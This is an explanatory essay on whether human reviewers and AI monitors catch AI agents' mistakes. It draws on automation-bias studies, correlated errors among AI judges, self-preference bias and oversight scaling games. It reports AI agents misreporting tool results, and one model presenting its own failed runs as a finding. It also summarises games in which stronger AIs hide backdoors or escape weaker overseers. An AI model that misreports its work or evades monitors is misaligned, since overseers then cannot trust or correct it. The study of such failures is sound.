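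Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often is at most weak evidence that people adapt.

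Better explanations and records won't solve the problem on their own, though Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that they will. Reading an explanation takes the same attention that supervising depletes, and a persuasive explanation can make people trust a wrong answer. Better software also can't remove a manager's productivity target.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers succeed at alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences rewards the agreeable, confident output that makes people less careful. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on user ratings, but it is less convincing against an agency that has tested its software on thousands of past claims and found that the software makes fewer mistakes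 than its staff.

### The policing dilemma

Human review may be unworkable even when the reviewer is alert and skilled. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that human review suits narrow AI, which does one defined task such as estimating whether someone will reoffend. The software produces a score with a known error rate, and the officer adds what she knows about the person without needing to redo the calculation.

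General-purpose AI, such as a language model that summarises a case file, does a police officer's analysis for her. To find an error in the summary, she has to either know the correct analysis already, which makes the summary redundant, or work it out, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force can't have both the full time savings and meaningful review.

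The first half of this dilemma doesn't always hold. An editor who could have written an article herself still saves time by correcting someone else's draft. Whether a police analyst saves time depends on how long a proper check takes. Suppose she needs five hours to summarise a file by hand, and one AI draft in ten is so bad that she has to write the summary herself. If a check takes one hour, she spends an average of an hour and a half per file and saves 70% of her time. If it takes four hours, she spends an average of four and a half and saves only 10%.

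Some answers are much quicker to check than to produce. A completed sudoku is the standard example, and Ana's payslip is another. If a summary gives a page number for every claim, the analyst can look each one up.

But page numbers don't help her find what the summary left out. Suppose a domestic-abuse file records three attacks and the AI mentions two, with correct references. The analyst can confirm both in a minute and never learn about the third. To rule out such omissions she has to read the file, which brings back the dilemma. Relins and Birks also cite tests by Rein in which code written by AI models was often unfit for use even when it passed automated checks. An easy check can therefore cover only part of what matters, and an agency that relies on it has to know which part.

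The dilemma also concerns only time. If an officer and an AI system analyse the same file separately and then compare results, the force saves no time, but it may miss fewer attacks. That could be worth the officer's time in a murder inquiry, though not for every burglary report.

Relins and Birks doubt that police can single out high-stakes uses of AI for full review, because a routine incident summary becomes high-stakes once a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child is in danger. They recommend that police rules distinguish narrow from general-purpose AI and that forces prefer narrow tools where these would work. They also recommend that forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers know how to evaluate it for specific police tasks, and that an independent regulator decide when the evidence is good enough. They want the pause now because a force that has come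 to depend on a tool will find it hard to give up.

Their argument also creates a difficulty for Green. If nobody agrees on what a correct summary looks like, an agency can't easily prove that its reviewers catch the incorrect ones. It could still test for particular failures, for instance by removing a known attack from 100 summaries and counting how many officers notice.

### What an agency would have to do

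The benefits agency would first state what its reviewers are for. If their job is to correct errors, the agency would test them on old claims with known answers, measure both the mistakes they catch and the correct decisions they wrongly overturn, and publish the results before the fraud agent handles any live claims. The official who chose the agent would be responsible for its faults, and reviewers would be responsible only for errors they had the time and information to notice.

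After launch, the agency would repeat the test with planted errors and have reviewers decide some claims without AI. If each of its 20 reviewers spent half a day a week on this practice, the agency would lose 10% of their time, or two full-time reviewers. Reviewers who handle only the escalated claims would then have about 43 minutes for each instead of 48, which is manageable. Reviewers who must approve all 4,000 daily claims would have about two minutes and ten seconds for each instead of two minutes and 24 seconds, and they would probably fail the test anyway.

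If they failed, the agency could give them more time and better information, then test them again. It could restrict the fraud agent to flagging claims for a full human investigation, or stop using it. Green would also let software decide alone where a rule leaves little discretion and tests show that the software applies it reliably. That might cover whether holiday pay counts as income, but not whether Ana hid the payment on purpose.

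## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested human reviewers much as the benefits agency would need to. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a practice environment, not on their own projects, and approved or refused the agent's requests one by one. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for.

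Human reviewers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's AI monitor stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and auto mode, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode did alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 5% of those it missed.

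Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't fully explain the misses, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even near the start.

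Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. The testers worked in a practice environment, so they lost nothing if a command wiped it, and people may look harder at requests that could delete their own work. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a monitor or tester that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

Data from real use support the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own settings, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, so for many programmers the realistic alternative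 to auto mode was no review.

A programmer can also often see the danger in the command itself, whereas Ana's reviewer would have to look at the payslip or ring the employer. Being able to do so might make her more useful than the testers were. The test is strong evidence against asking people to click through a stream of routine requests, but much weaker evidence about a caseworker with a file and 48 minutes.

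### Better than the person, worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with an AI system, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. To compare results across different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of individual scores. A value of 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

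People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64, but they did worse, by 0.23, than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, roughly as a benefits reviewer does.

The average hides a split. When people were better than the AI at a task, the pair beat both of them, with a gain of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. One team of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design and an AI that was right 73% of the time:

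| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Someone who knows birds can tell when the AI has confused two species. When the AI disagrees with a reviewer who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones, that reviewer has little basis for deciding which judgment is right. If they are right, human review should lose its value as AI becomes better at the task than the reviewers, even if they work as hard as before.

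Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, such as chatbots, with 420 papers that hardly overlapped with the first set. They found the same pattern: people with AI beat people without it by 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. Pairs did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task.

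AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. A more serious limitation is that few experiments measured the AI alone, so the 0.35 figure is based on 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. Results also varied enormously between experiments. An agency can't infer how well its own reviewers perform from an average that mixes speed, accuracy and the quality of creative writing.

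Participants in these experiments may also do worse than experienced reviewers because they usually get no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, participants judged 30 cases in one session, without practicing first or finding out which answers were right. Only ten studies included any feedback on outcomes.

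Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. Human-AI pairs given both feedback and explanations outperformed the better of the human or the AI alone by about 0.3, while pairs given explanations without feedback fell short by 0.31. An explanation may be persuasive even when the answer is wrong, and people who never see the outcome can't learn which explanations to distrust. The 0.3 figure comes from only 24 comparisons, though, and the true effect could be zero. No study in the set varied feedback alone, so Berger and colleagues can't show that it caused the difference.

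Benefits reviewers are closer to the participants who received no feedback. A reviewer who wrongly approves Ana's suspension may never learn of the mistake, because another office handles the appeal. The agency could send reviewers the outcome of every appeal against a decision they approved, but they still wouldn't learn of errors in cases where the claimant gave up or the agency paid someone by mistake.

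### Doctors and wrong advice

Results averaged over right and wrong AI answers can't show how reviewers perform when the AI is wrong, which is when they are needed. Medical researchers have tested this directly by giving doctors bad advice.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Next to each scan was a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

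| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got most of these scans wrong. No patient's health depended on their ratings in this experiment, as it normally would at work. The suggestions were also wrong much more often than a good product's would be. That could make the results too pessimistic or too optimistic, since frequent errors give people more reason to be suspicious than rare ones.

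Language models produce paragraphs of reasoning instead of a single rating, which might make their mistakes either easier to spot or more convincing. A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and let them consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. NEJM Clinician reported that about 70% of the doctors chose to consult the chatbot.

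After statistical adjustment, the difference averaged 14 points across all six cases, three of which had correct advice in both groups. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

The trial compared good advice with bad, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better with no AI. Another experiment, with 223 health professionals, suggests they might have. Wrong advice pushed participants' accuracy well below what they achieved unaided, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The review adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, which supports the distinction between Ana's payslip and a long case summary.

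But doctors don't always copy the machine. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had adopted the chatbot's assessments. A statistical test could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot, but the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored it when it was right.

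People also ignore good advice from AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. The typical score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Deferring to the AI more often would have helped these doctors, though it hurt the radiologists.

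### Caseworkers who noticed

The best evidence that officials can catch a machine's mistakes comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the exception that Green acknowledged. When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has used hundreds of items in county records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. The score estimates how likely the child is to end up in care or the family is to be reported again. If the score for risk of care is 18 or higher, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

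Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database searches were returning zeros where there should have been records, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. This gave De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a rare chance to study errors that nobody had planted. They recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what workers saw and did. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to override it.

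These workers had advantages that the radiologists lacked. They had heard the call and could open the records that the tool had misread. The tool's designers also expected them to weigh its score against other information, so disagreeing with it was an ordinary part of the job.

The study shows that people with independent information can notice when software has bad data, but not that they predict abuse better than software with good data does. Most of the scores that workers saw were correct or nearly so, and many of the errors were mild. In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the tool would have produced with the right data. It may still have been a fair guess about the child, and a correctly calculated score may have been a bad one. In a 2022 version of the paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova replaced "erroneous" in the title with "misestimated".

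Still, the problem in Ana's case is bad data, and a reviewer who could see the original payslip would have much the same advantage as the call workers.

Child welfare workers in Douglas County, Colorado, mostly disregarded their risk-scoring tool. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of team meetings about 207 reports of maltreatment. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see a risk score. Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said that the tool relied too much on the family's history or didn't account for the context. The researchers found only two instances in which a high score changed the team's decision.

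These teams did not show automation bias, but it isn't clear from the transcripts whether the teams or the scores were right. The teams were probably right to ignore some of the middling scores. At the time, even a child with the maximum score of 20 had only a 35% chance of entering care within two years, and for scores below 9 the chance was less than 5%.

An override rate alone therefore can't show whether review works. Suppose reviewers at the benefits agency overturn 20 of every 1,000 suspensions. They may have caught all 20 of the fraud agent's mistakes, or let those through and overturned 20 correct decisions. A rate close to zero would be a bad sign only if the agent makes mistakes that the reviewers could have found. To find out whether review works, the agency has to investigate samples of both overrides and approvals.

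Experienced reviewers may rely less on the machine. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers at a child-abuse hotline kept closer to the risk scores than senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. This fits Bainbridge's worry about operators who never did the job by hand. But the senior workers were also far more likely to order an investigation at any given score, and their independence doesn't show that the extra investigations were justified.

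### Recording a view first

One of Mitchell and colleagues' remedies is for reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analysed seven medical datasets collected this way. In each, doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the answer of a real or simulated AI, and then made a final decision.

The researchers also proved that the pair is more accurate than the AI if, and only if, more than half of the doctor's overrides are right. The proof assumes that when doctor and AI agree, the final decision is the answer they agreed on. The pair can then differ from the AI only when the doctor overrides it, and each override either corrects a mistake or replaces a right answer with a wrong one. By the same reasoning, the pair is more accurate than the doctor alone if more than half of the doctor's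 changes of mind are improvements.

The last column is calculated from the published counts. An override here means any case in which the doctor kept a first answer that differed from the AI's.

| Diagnosis | Doctor's first answer | AI alone | Final decision | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
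| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

The final decision was more accurate than the doctor's first answer in all seven, but more accurate than the AI in only three. In those three, the doctors' first answers were already more accurate than the AI's, which is consistent with the 2024 meta-analysis.

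Unlike the radiologists reading mammograms, these doctors tended to keep their first answers when the AI disagreed. When the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 2,512 of 3,367 cases (75%). But when the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right, the doctor kept the wrong answer in 1,944 of 3,660 cases (53%). The large endoscopy studies dominate these totals, though doctors kept most of their wrong answers in five of the seven datasets.

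Recording a view first may therefore replace one bias with another, since people are reluctant to drop an answer they have committed to. The change would be worthwhile for an agency whose main fear is that reviewers will rubber-stamp wrongful suspensions, but harmful where the software is usually right and the reviewers are usually wrong. None of the seven studies included a group that saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell how much of the doctors' stubbornness came from recording their view first.

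The X-ray result may also be partly due to doctors looking at the images a second time. In 14 cases both the doctor and the AI were wrong at first, and in ten of them the doctor ended up with the right answer. Only seven doctors took part, so the big gain may not recur in a larger study.

### Warnings, planted errors and fewer cases

The evidence for warning reviewers about a particular answer is stronger because it comes from a randomised trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong in three cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a rating and a green, amber or red light for each piece of advice. The light showed the average verdict of three other language models.

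The doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher. The true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 points, and the trial can't separate the effects of the lights and the general accuracy figure. In the earlier trial in Pakistan, bad advice lowered scores by 14 points, so the warnings may have recovered about half the loss, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

This repair combines an AI monitor, which shows the doctor where to look, with a doctor who decides. The monitor wouldn't help much with mistakes that all three models share, and a green light on a wrong answer could make the doctor more confident in it. The published comparison doesn't include leaving the doctor out and letting the other models correct ChatGPT.

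It is harder to judge whether planting errors would improve review, because the medical trials used them to measure doctors' performance and did not test whether regular exposure keeps people alert. The mammography results suggest that exposure alone isn't enough, since the radiologists saw 12 wrong suggestions in 40 scans and still followed most of them. Yin and colleagues propose bonuses for catching planted errors, which would also give reviewers feedback on their performance. The idea deserves a trial with real caseworkers.

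The other proposal is to give reviewers fewer, harder cases. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 2025) asked four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for errors the AI was prone to, or to concentrate on borderline grades.

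The workshops recorded what people thought of these approaches, but not how many wrong grades they found. The experimental evidence is also limited. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average, those pairs did better than either people or AI alone, by 0.22, but with so few results the real effect could be negative. The larger set of experiments in *AutoAnalysis* supports dividing the work, though the experiments that divided it may have differed in other ways.

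If the software sends reviewers only the cases it classifies as hard, they also never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Call workers in Allegheny County could catch bad scores partly because they handled every call, including those where the tool had not detected that its data was wrong.

### When review adds accuracy

These studies suggest that a reviewer improves on the machine when she could judge the cases she reviews at least as well on her own, or when she has relevant information that it lacks. She also needs a quick way to check its answer and a way to learn when she was wrong. If the machine is better at the task and she sees only its output, she will probably make the result worse if she overrides it often and change nothing if she doesn't.

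Faas and colleagues draw on a list of requirements for effective oversight that includes the motivation to do the job properly, in addition to the information, skill and authority that a substantive decision role requires. The coding testers had the authority to refuse any request and presumably the skill to recognise a clearly dangerous one, so motivation may well be part of what they lacked.

An agency has to apply these conditions to each type of case separately, because overall accuracy can mislead. In an invented example, the fraud agent proposes 1,000 suspensions. It is right on 98% of the 900 ordinary cases, but on only 60% of the 100 that involve lump sums from former employers. Reviewers working without the agent would be right on 90% of each type.

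| Who decides | Mistakes on ordinary cases | Mistakes on lump sums | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides everything | 18 | 40 | 58 |
| Reviewers decide everything | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| The agent decides ordinary cases, reviewers decide lump sums | 18 | 10 | 28 |

An overall test would show that the agent is more accurate than the reviewers, and the agency might conclude that it no longer needs them. But the reviewers would prevent 30 of the agent's 40 mistakes on lump sums.

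Suppose the reviewers also check the 900 ordinary cases, catching half of the agent's 18 mistakes but wrongly overturning 2% of its 882 correct decisions. They would prevent nine wrongful suspensions and cause about 18 wrongful payments. The extra checking would be worthwhile only if a wrongful suspension does at least about twice as much harm as a wrongful payment, which many people would say it does, and if the reviewers had no better use for their time.

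To get its own figures, the agency could have the agent and the reviewers decide the same sample of claims separately, then investigate every claim on which they differ. It would also have to investigate some of the claims on which they agree. In Anthropic's test, the tester and auto mode both approved 110 of the dangerous commands, and checking only the disagreements would have missed those 110.

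## Can AI systems be trusted to check other AI systems?

Supervisors who no longer read every decision learn about most problems from an AI monitor. If the monitor misses the same errors as the agents it checks, the supervisors see a clean report and have no reason to look further.

Using one advanced AI agent to monitor another is already typical, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The monitor reviews the other agent's actions and the text in which that agent plans them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many of the techniques are new and that researchers don't yet understand their limits well.

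### What a monitor does better than a tired person

An AI monitor can read every message, including those between agents that no person would open, and it doesn't tire. In Anthropic's test, auto mode stopped 89% of the dangerous commands and did no worse late in a session than at the start.

Monitors are also cheap. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two AI models scored 2,000 chatbot answers for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity for $77.81, or about four cents an answer. It estimates that human scoring would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. At the AI models' rate, the invented benefits agency could check all 4,000 of its daily claims for about $160, though claim files are longer than chatbot answers and would cost more. Checking the million messages its agents exchange each day would cost about $40,000 a day,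 so the agency would need a cheaper filter for those.

AI judges also agree with people fairly well. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which two people agreed about 81% of the time on which of two chatbot answers was better, while the AI model GPT-4 agreed with people 80 to 85% of the time. But that benchmark measured preferences, and a monitor that shares most people's preferences can still be wrong on a question that has a right answer, such as whether Ana's holiday pay counts as income.

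### Two monitors with the same blind spot

An agency that doesn't fully trust one monitor can add a second and block any message that either of them flags. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of bad messages. The share that both miss is

0.10 × (the share of the first monitor's misses that the second also misses)

If the two monitors' errors are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, so together they miss 1%. If their errors are identical, the second monitor adds nothing and they still miss 10%. The last column of the table applies this to the 100 bad messages a day in the earlier example.

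| Share of the first monitor's misses that the second also misses | Share that both miss | Bad messages that get through each day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 1% | 1 |
| 30% | 3% | 3 |
| 50% | 5% | 5 |
| 100% (identical errors) | 10% | 10 |

An agency can't tell which row it is in by checking how often its monitors agree. Two independent monitors that are each right 90% of the time are both right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they match in 82% of cases by chance alone. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency that corrects for this:

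k = (observed matches − matches expected by chance) / (1 − matches expected by chance)

The value of k is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. In the 50% row, the monitors match on 90% of bad messages, only 8 percentage points more than the 82% expected from independent errors, but k is 0.44.

AI models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how hundreds of models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one dataset of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points once the researchers accounted for other features. More accurate models also had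 more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

The 60% figure doesn't belong in the table above. It measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but the table depends on how often the second monitor is wrong when the first one is. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. And if the answer key contains a mistake, every good model will give the same "wrong" answer.

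An AI judge's own errors distort how it marks other models. Kim and colleagues had one model mark another by comparing the other model's answers with its own. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it counted shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate ones because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own were wrong. A monitor weaker than the benefits agency's agents could therefore pass bad decisions and flag good ones.

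Goel and colleagues found a similar bias in nine AI judges that marked written answers without an answer key. One judge, a large model from the Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. In a separate analysis of 130 models, they compared models of similar ability from different developers and found that the more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were.

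The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But two newer monitors that miss the same 2% of faults would together let through 2%, twice the 1% that would get past two older monitors that each miss 10% independently.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that adding more judges doesn't remove a bias they all share. In that study, AI judges' ratings of how a model behaved tended to match the model's own description of itself, while people's ratings of the same behaviour did not. This is worrying because a monitor is supposed to judge an agent by what it does.

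### Do models favour their own work?

A monitor may be most lenient when it checks work by another copy of the same model. This is hard to test, because a strong model may pick its own answer because that answer is better. Yang and colleagues tried to control for this by comparing only answers that their two AI scorers had rated within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. They counted how often each model chose its own answer, and used its choices between other models' answers to correct for its general tastes. More capable models were often at least as biased toward their own answers as weaker ones.

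Asking the judge to compare one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. One weakness of the study is that AI models also decided which answers were equally good. Human experts who sorted 1,000 answers by quality agreed with those decisions for about 80% of pairs, although the researchers deliberately chose hard cases.

Medical AI shows the same bias, though unevenly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that AI judges ranked their own answers to medical questions higher than other AI judges ranked them. No doctors rated the answers, so some may have deserved the higher rank. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias in the rankings.

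*The Quiet Bundling* describes a test in which two coding agents reviewed 25 pieces of code with randomly assigned labels that credited the code to Claude, OpenAI's Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Neither agent rated code more highly when the label named its own company's product.

These results are compatible if the bias comes from the text rather than the name attached to it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to how predictable a text is to the model judging it. A model's own phrasing and reasoning are predictable to it, so hiding the author's name from a monitor would probably do little to reduce the bias.

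Models can also misjudge their own work when there is no other answer to compare it with. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests by the research group Epoch AI in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit in an experiment so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A second copy of GPT-6 Astra might have caught the mistake, but it could just as easily have accepted the explanation.

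At the benefits agency, self-preference could make a monitor more lenient towards claims written by an app that uses the same model than towards claims people wrote themselves. The agency could check for this by submitting the same facts twice, once in a claim written by the app and once in a claim written by a person.

### When the agent is stronger than the monitor

An agency that buys a cheap monitor may get one that is less capable than the agents it checks. A developer has the same problem whenever it builds a model more capable than any it already trusts.

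Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the problem with four games in which an AI overseer tries to stop an AI opponent from deceiving it or breaking the rules. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which is best known from chess. If the overseer's rating at a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

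An overseer whose skill at the game is 400 points below its opponent's therefore wins one time in 11. But a model's general ability doesn't translate directly into skill at a particular game. The researchers measured how each side's skill at the game rose with general ability, and used this to estimate the overseer's chances against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
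|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Hear two sides argue and choose the correct one | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a fictional scenario | 9.4% |

The debate result is hardly a success, since a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. Success rates also fall as the gap grows. The estimates already assume that the overseers use the best number of steps, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 70% of the time both succeed only 49% of the time.

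How much the stronger side gains depends on the game. More capable models were better overseers but hardly better opponents in Debate and Wargames, while in Backdoor Code capability helped the opponent more than the overseer. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start and in which added capability helps the overseer more than its opponent. The benefits agency could do this by requiring the fraud agent to attach the supporting document to every proposed suspension, because checking a payslip takes much less skill than investigating a claim.

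The percentages come from simplified games in which the opponents had instructions to deceive, so they don't predict how often a monitor would miss an honest mistake in a benefits claim. Still, given these results, it is risky to assume that a monitor that works well today will still work after the agency upgrades its agents. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) also reported that many of the properties that allow people to monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

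### Faults that arise between agents

Ana's trouble began when her app left one fact out of her claim, and small losses like this add up. If each handoff between agents preserves every relevant fact 98% of the time, nearly one case in five would be missing something after ten handoffs (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%). A monitor that reads one message at a time can't detect a missing fact unless it has another source of information about it.

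False information can also spread from one agent to the next. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that invent tools, use real tools with the wrong settings or misreport what a tool returned. Later agents may respond sensibly to the false result, so each of their steps looks fine. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that found efforts to improve models' reasoning make these tool errors worse. They argue that developers can't test every possible sequence of actions in advance, so checks have to happen while the agents are working.

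Agents that follow their instructions can still produce a bad result together. Suppose the fraud agent adds ten points to a claim's risk score every time the claimant's details change, and the eligibility agent responds to any rise in the score by asking the claimant to confirm her details again. The fraud agent counts each confirmation as another change. A claimant who starts with a score of 45 and moves house once would go to 55, then 65, then 75, and the payment agent would suspend her claim. A monitor would find nothing wrong with any single message. To catch the loop, it would need the claim's whole history and a rule for flagging scores that rise without new facts.

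AI systems can produce a joint failure without exchanging messages. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 employers had ranked the applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been weak candidates whom careful human recruiters would also have rejected. But similar models also repeat one another's mistaken rejections, and no employer could have detected this from its own records.

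The same could happen to Ana if the public agencies that handle her income support, housing and health coverage all used similar models. She might lose all three because the models made the same misreading, while each agency's monitor reported a normal refusal rate. Only someone who compared records across agencies would notice.

### What people still have to do

Critics compare AI that checks AI to a police force that governs itself. Kazim, who wants independent monitors, replies in SiliconANGLE that the comparison holds only if the oversight is opaque and self-referential. Buying the monitor from a different company addresses the conflict of interest but does much less to prevent shared errors, as the small differences between companies in Kim and colleagues' data show.

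A second monitor's overall accuracy matters less than whether it catches what the first one misses. Suppose the first monitor misses 10% of faults. A second monitor that also misses 10%, including half of the faults the first one missed, leaves 5% undetected. A weaker one that misses 20%, but independently of the first, leaves only 2%. The weaker monitor is the better choice unless it raises many more false alarms.

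Similarly, Goel and colleagues found that stronger models trained on answers from weaker ones improved more if the two had been making different mistakes.

Giving the monitors different evidence may help more than buying them from different companies. Two excellent models given only a record of an undeclared $1,400 payment will probably both flag Ana for possibly hiding income. A simple non-AI program could clear her by checking her payslip for a holiday-pay line.

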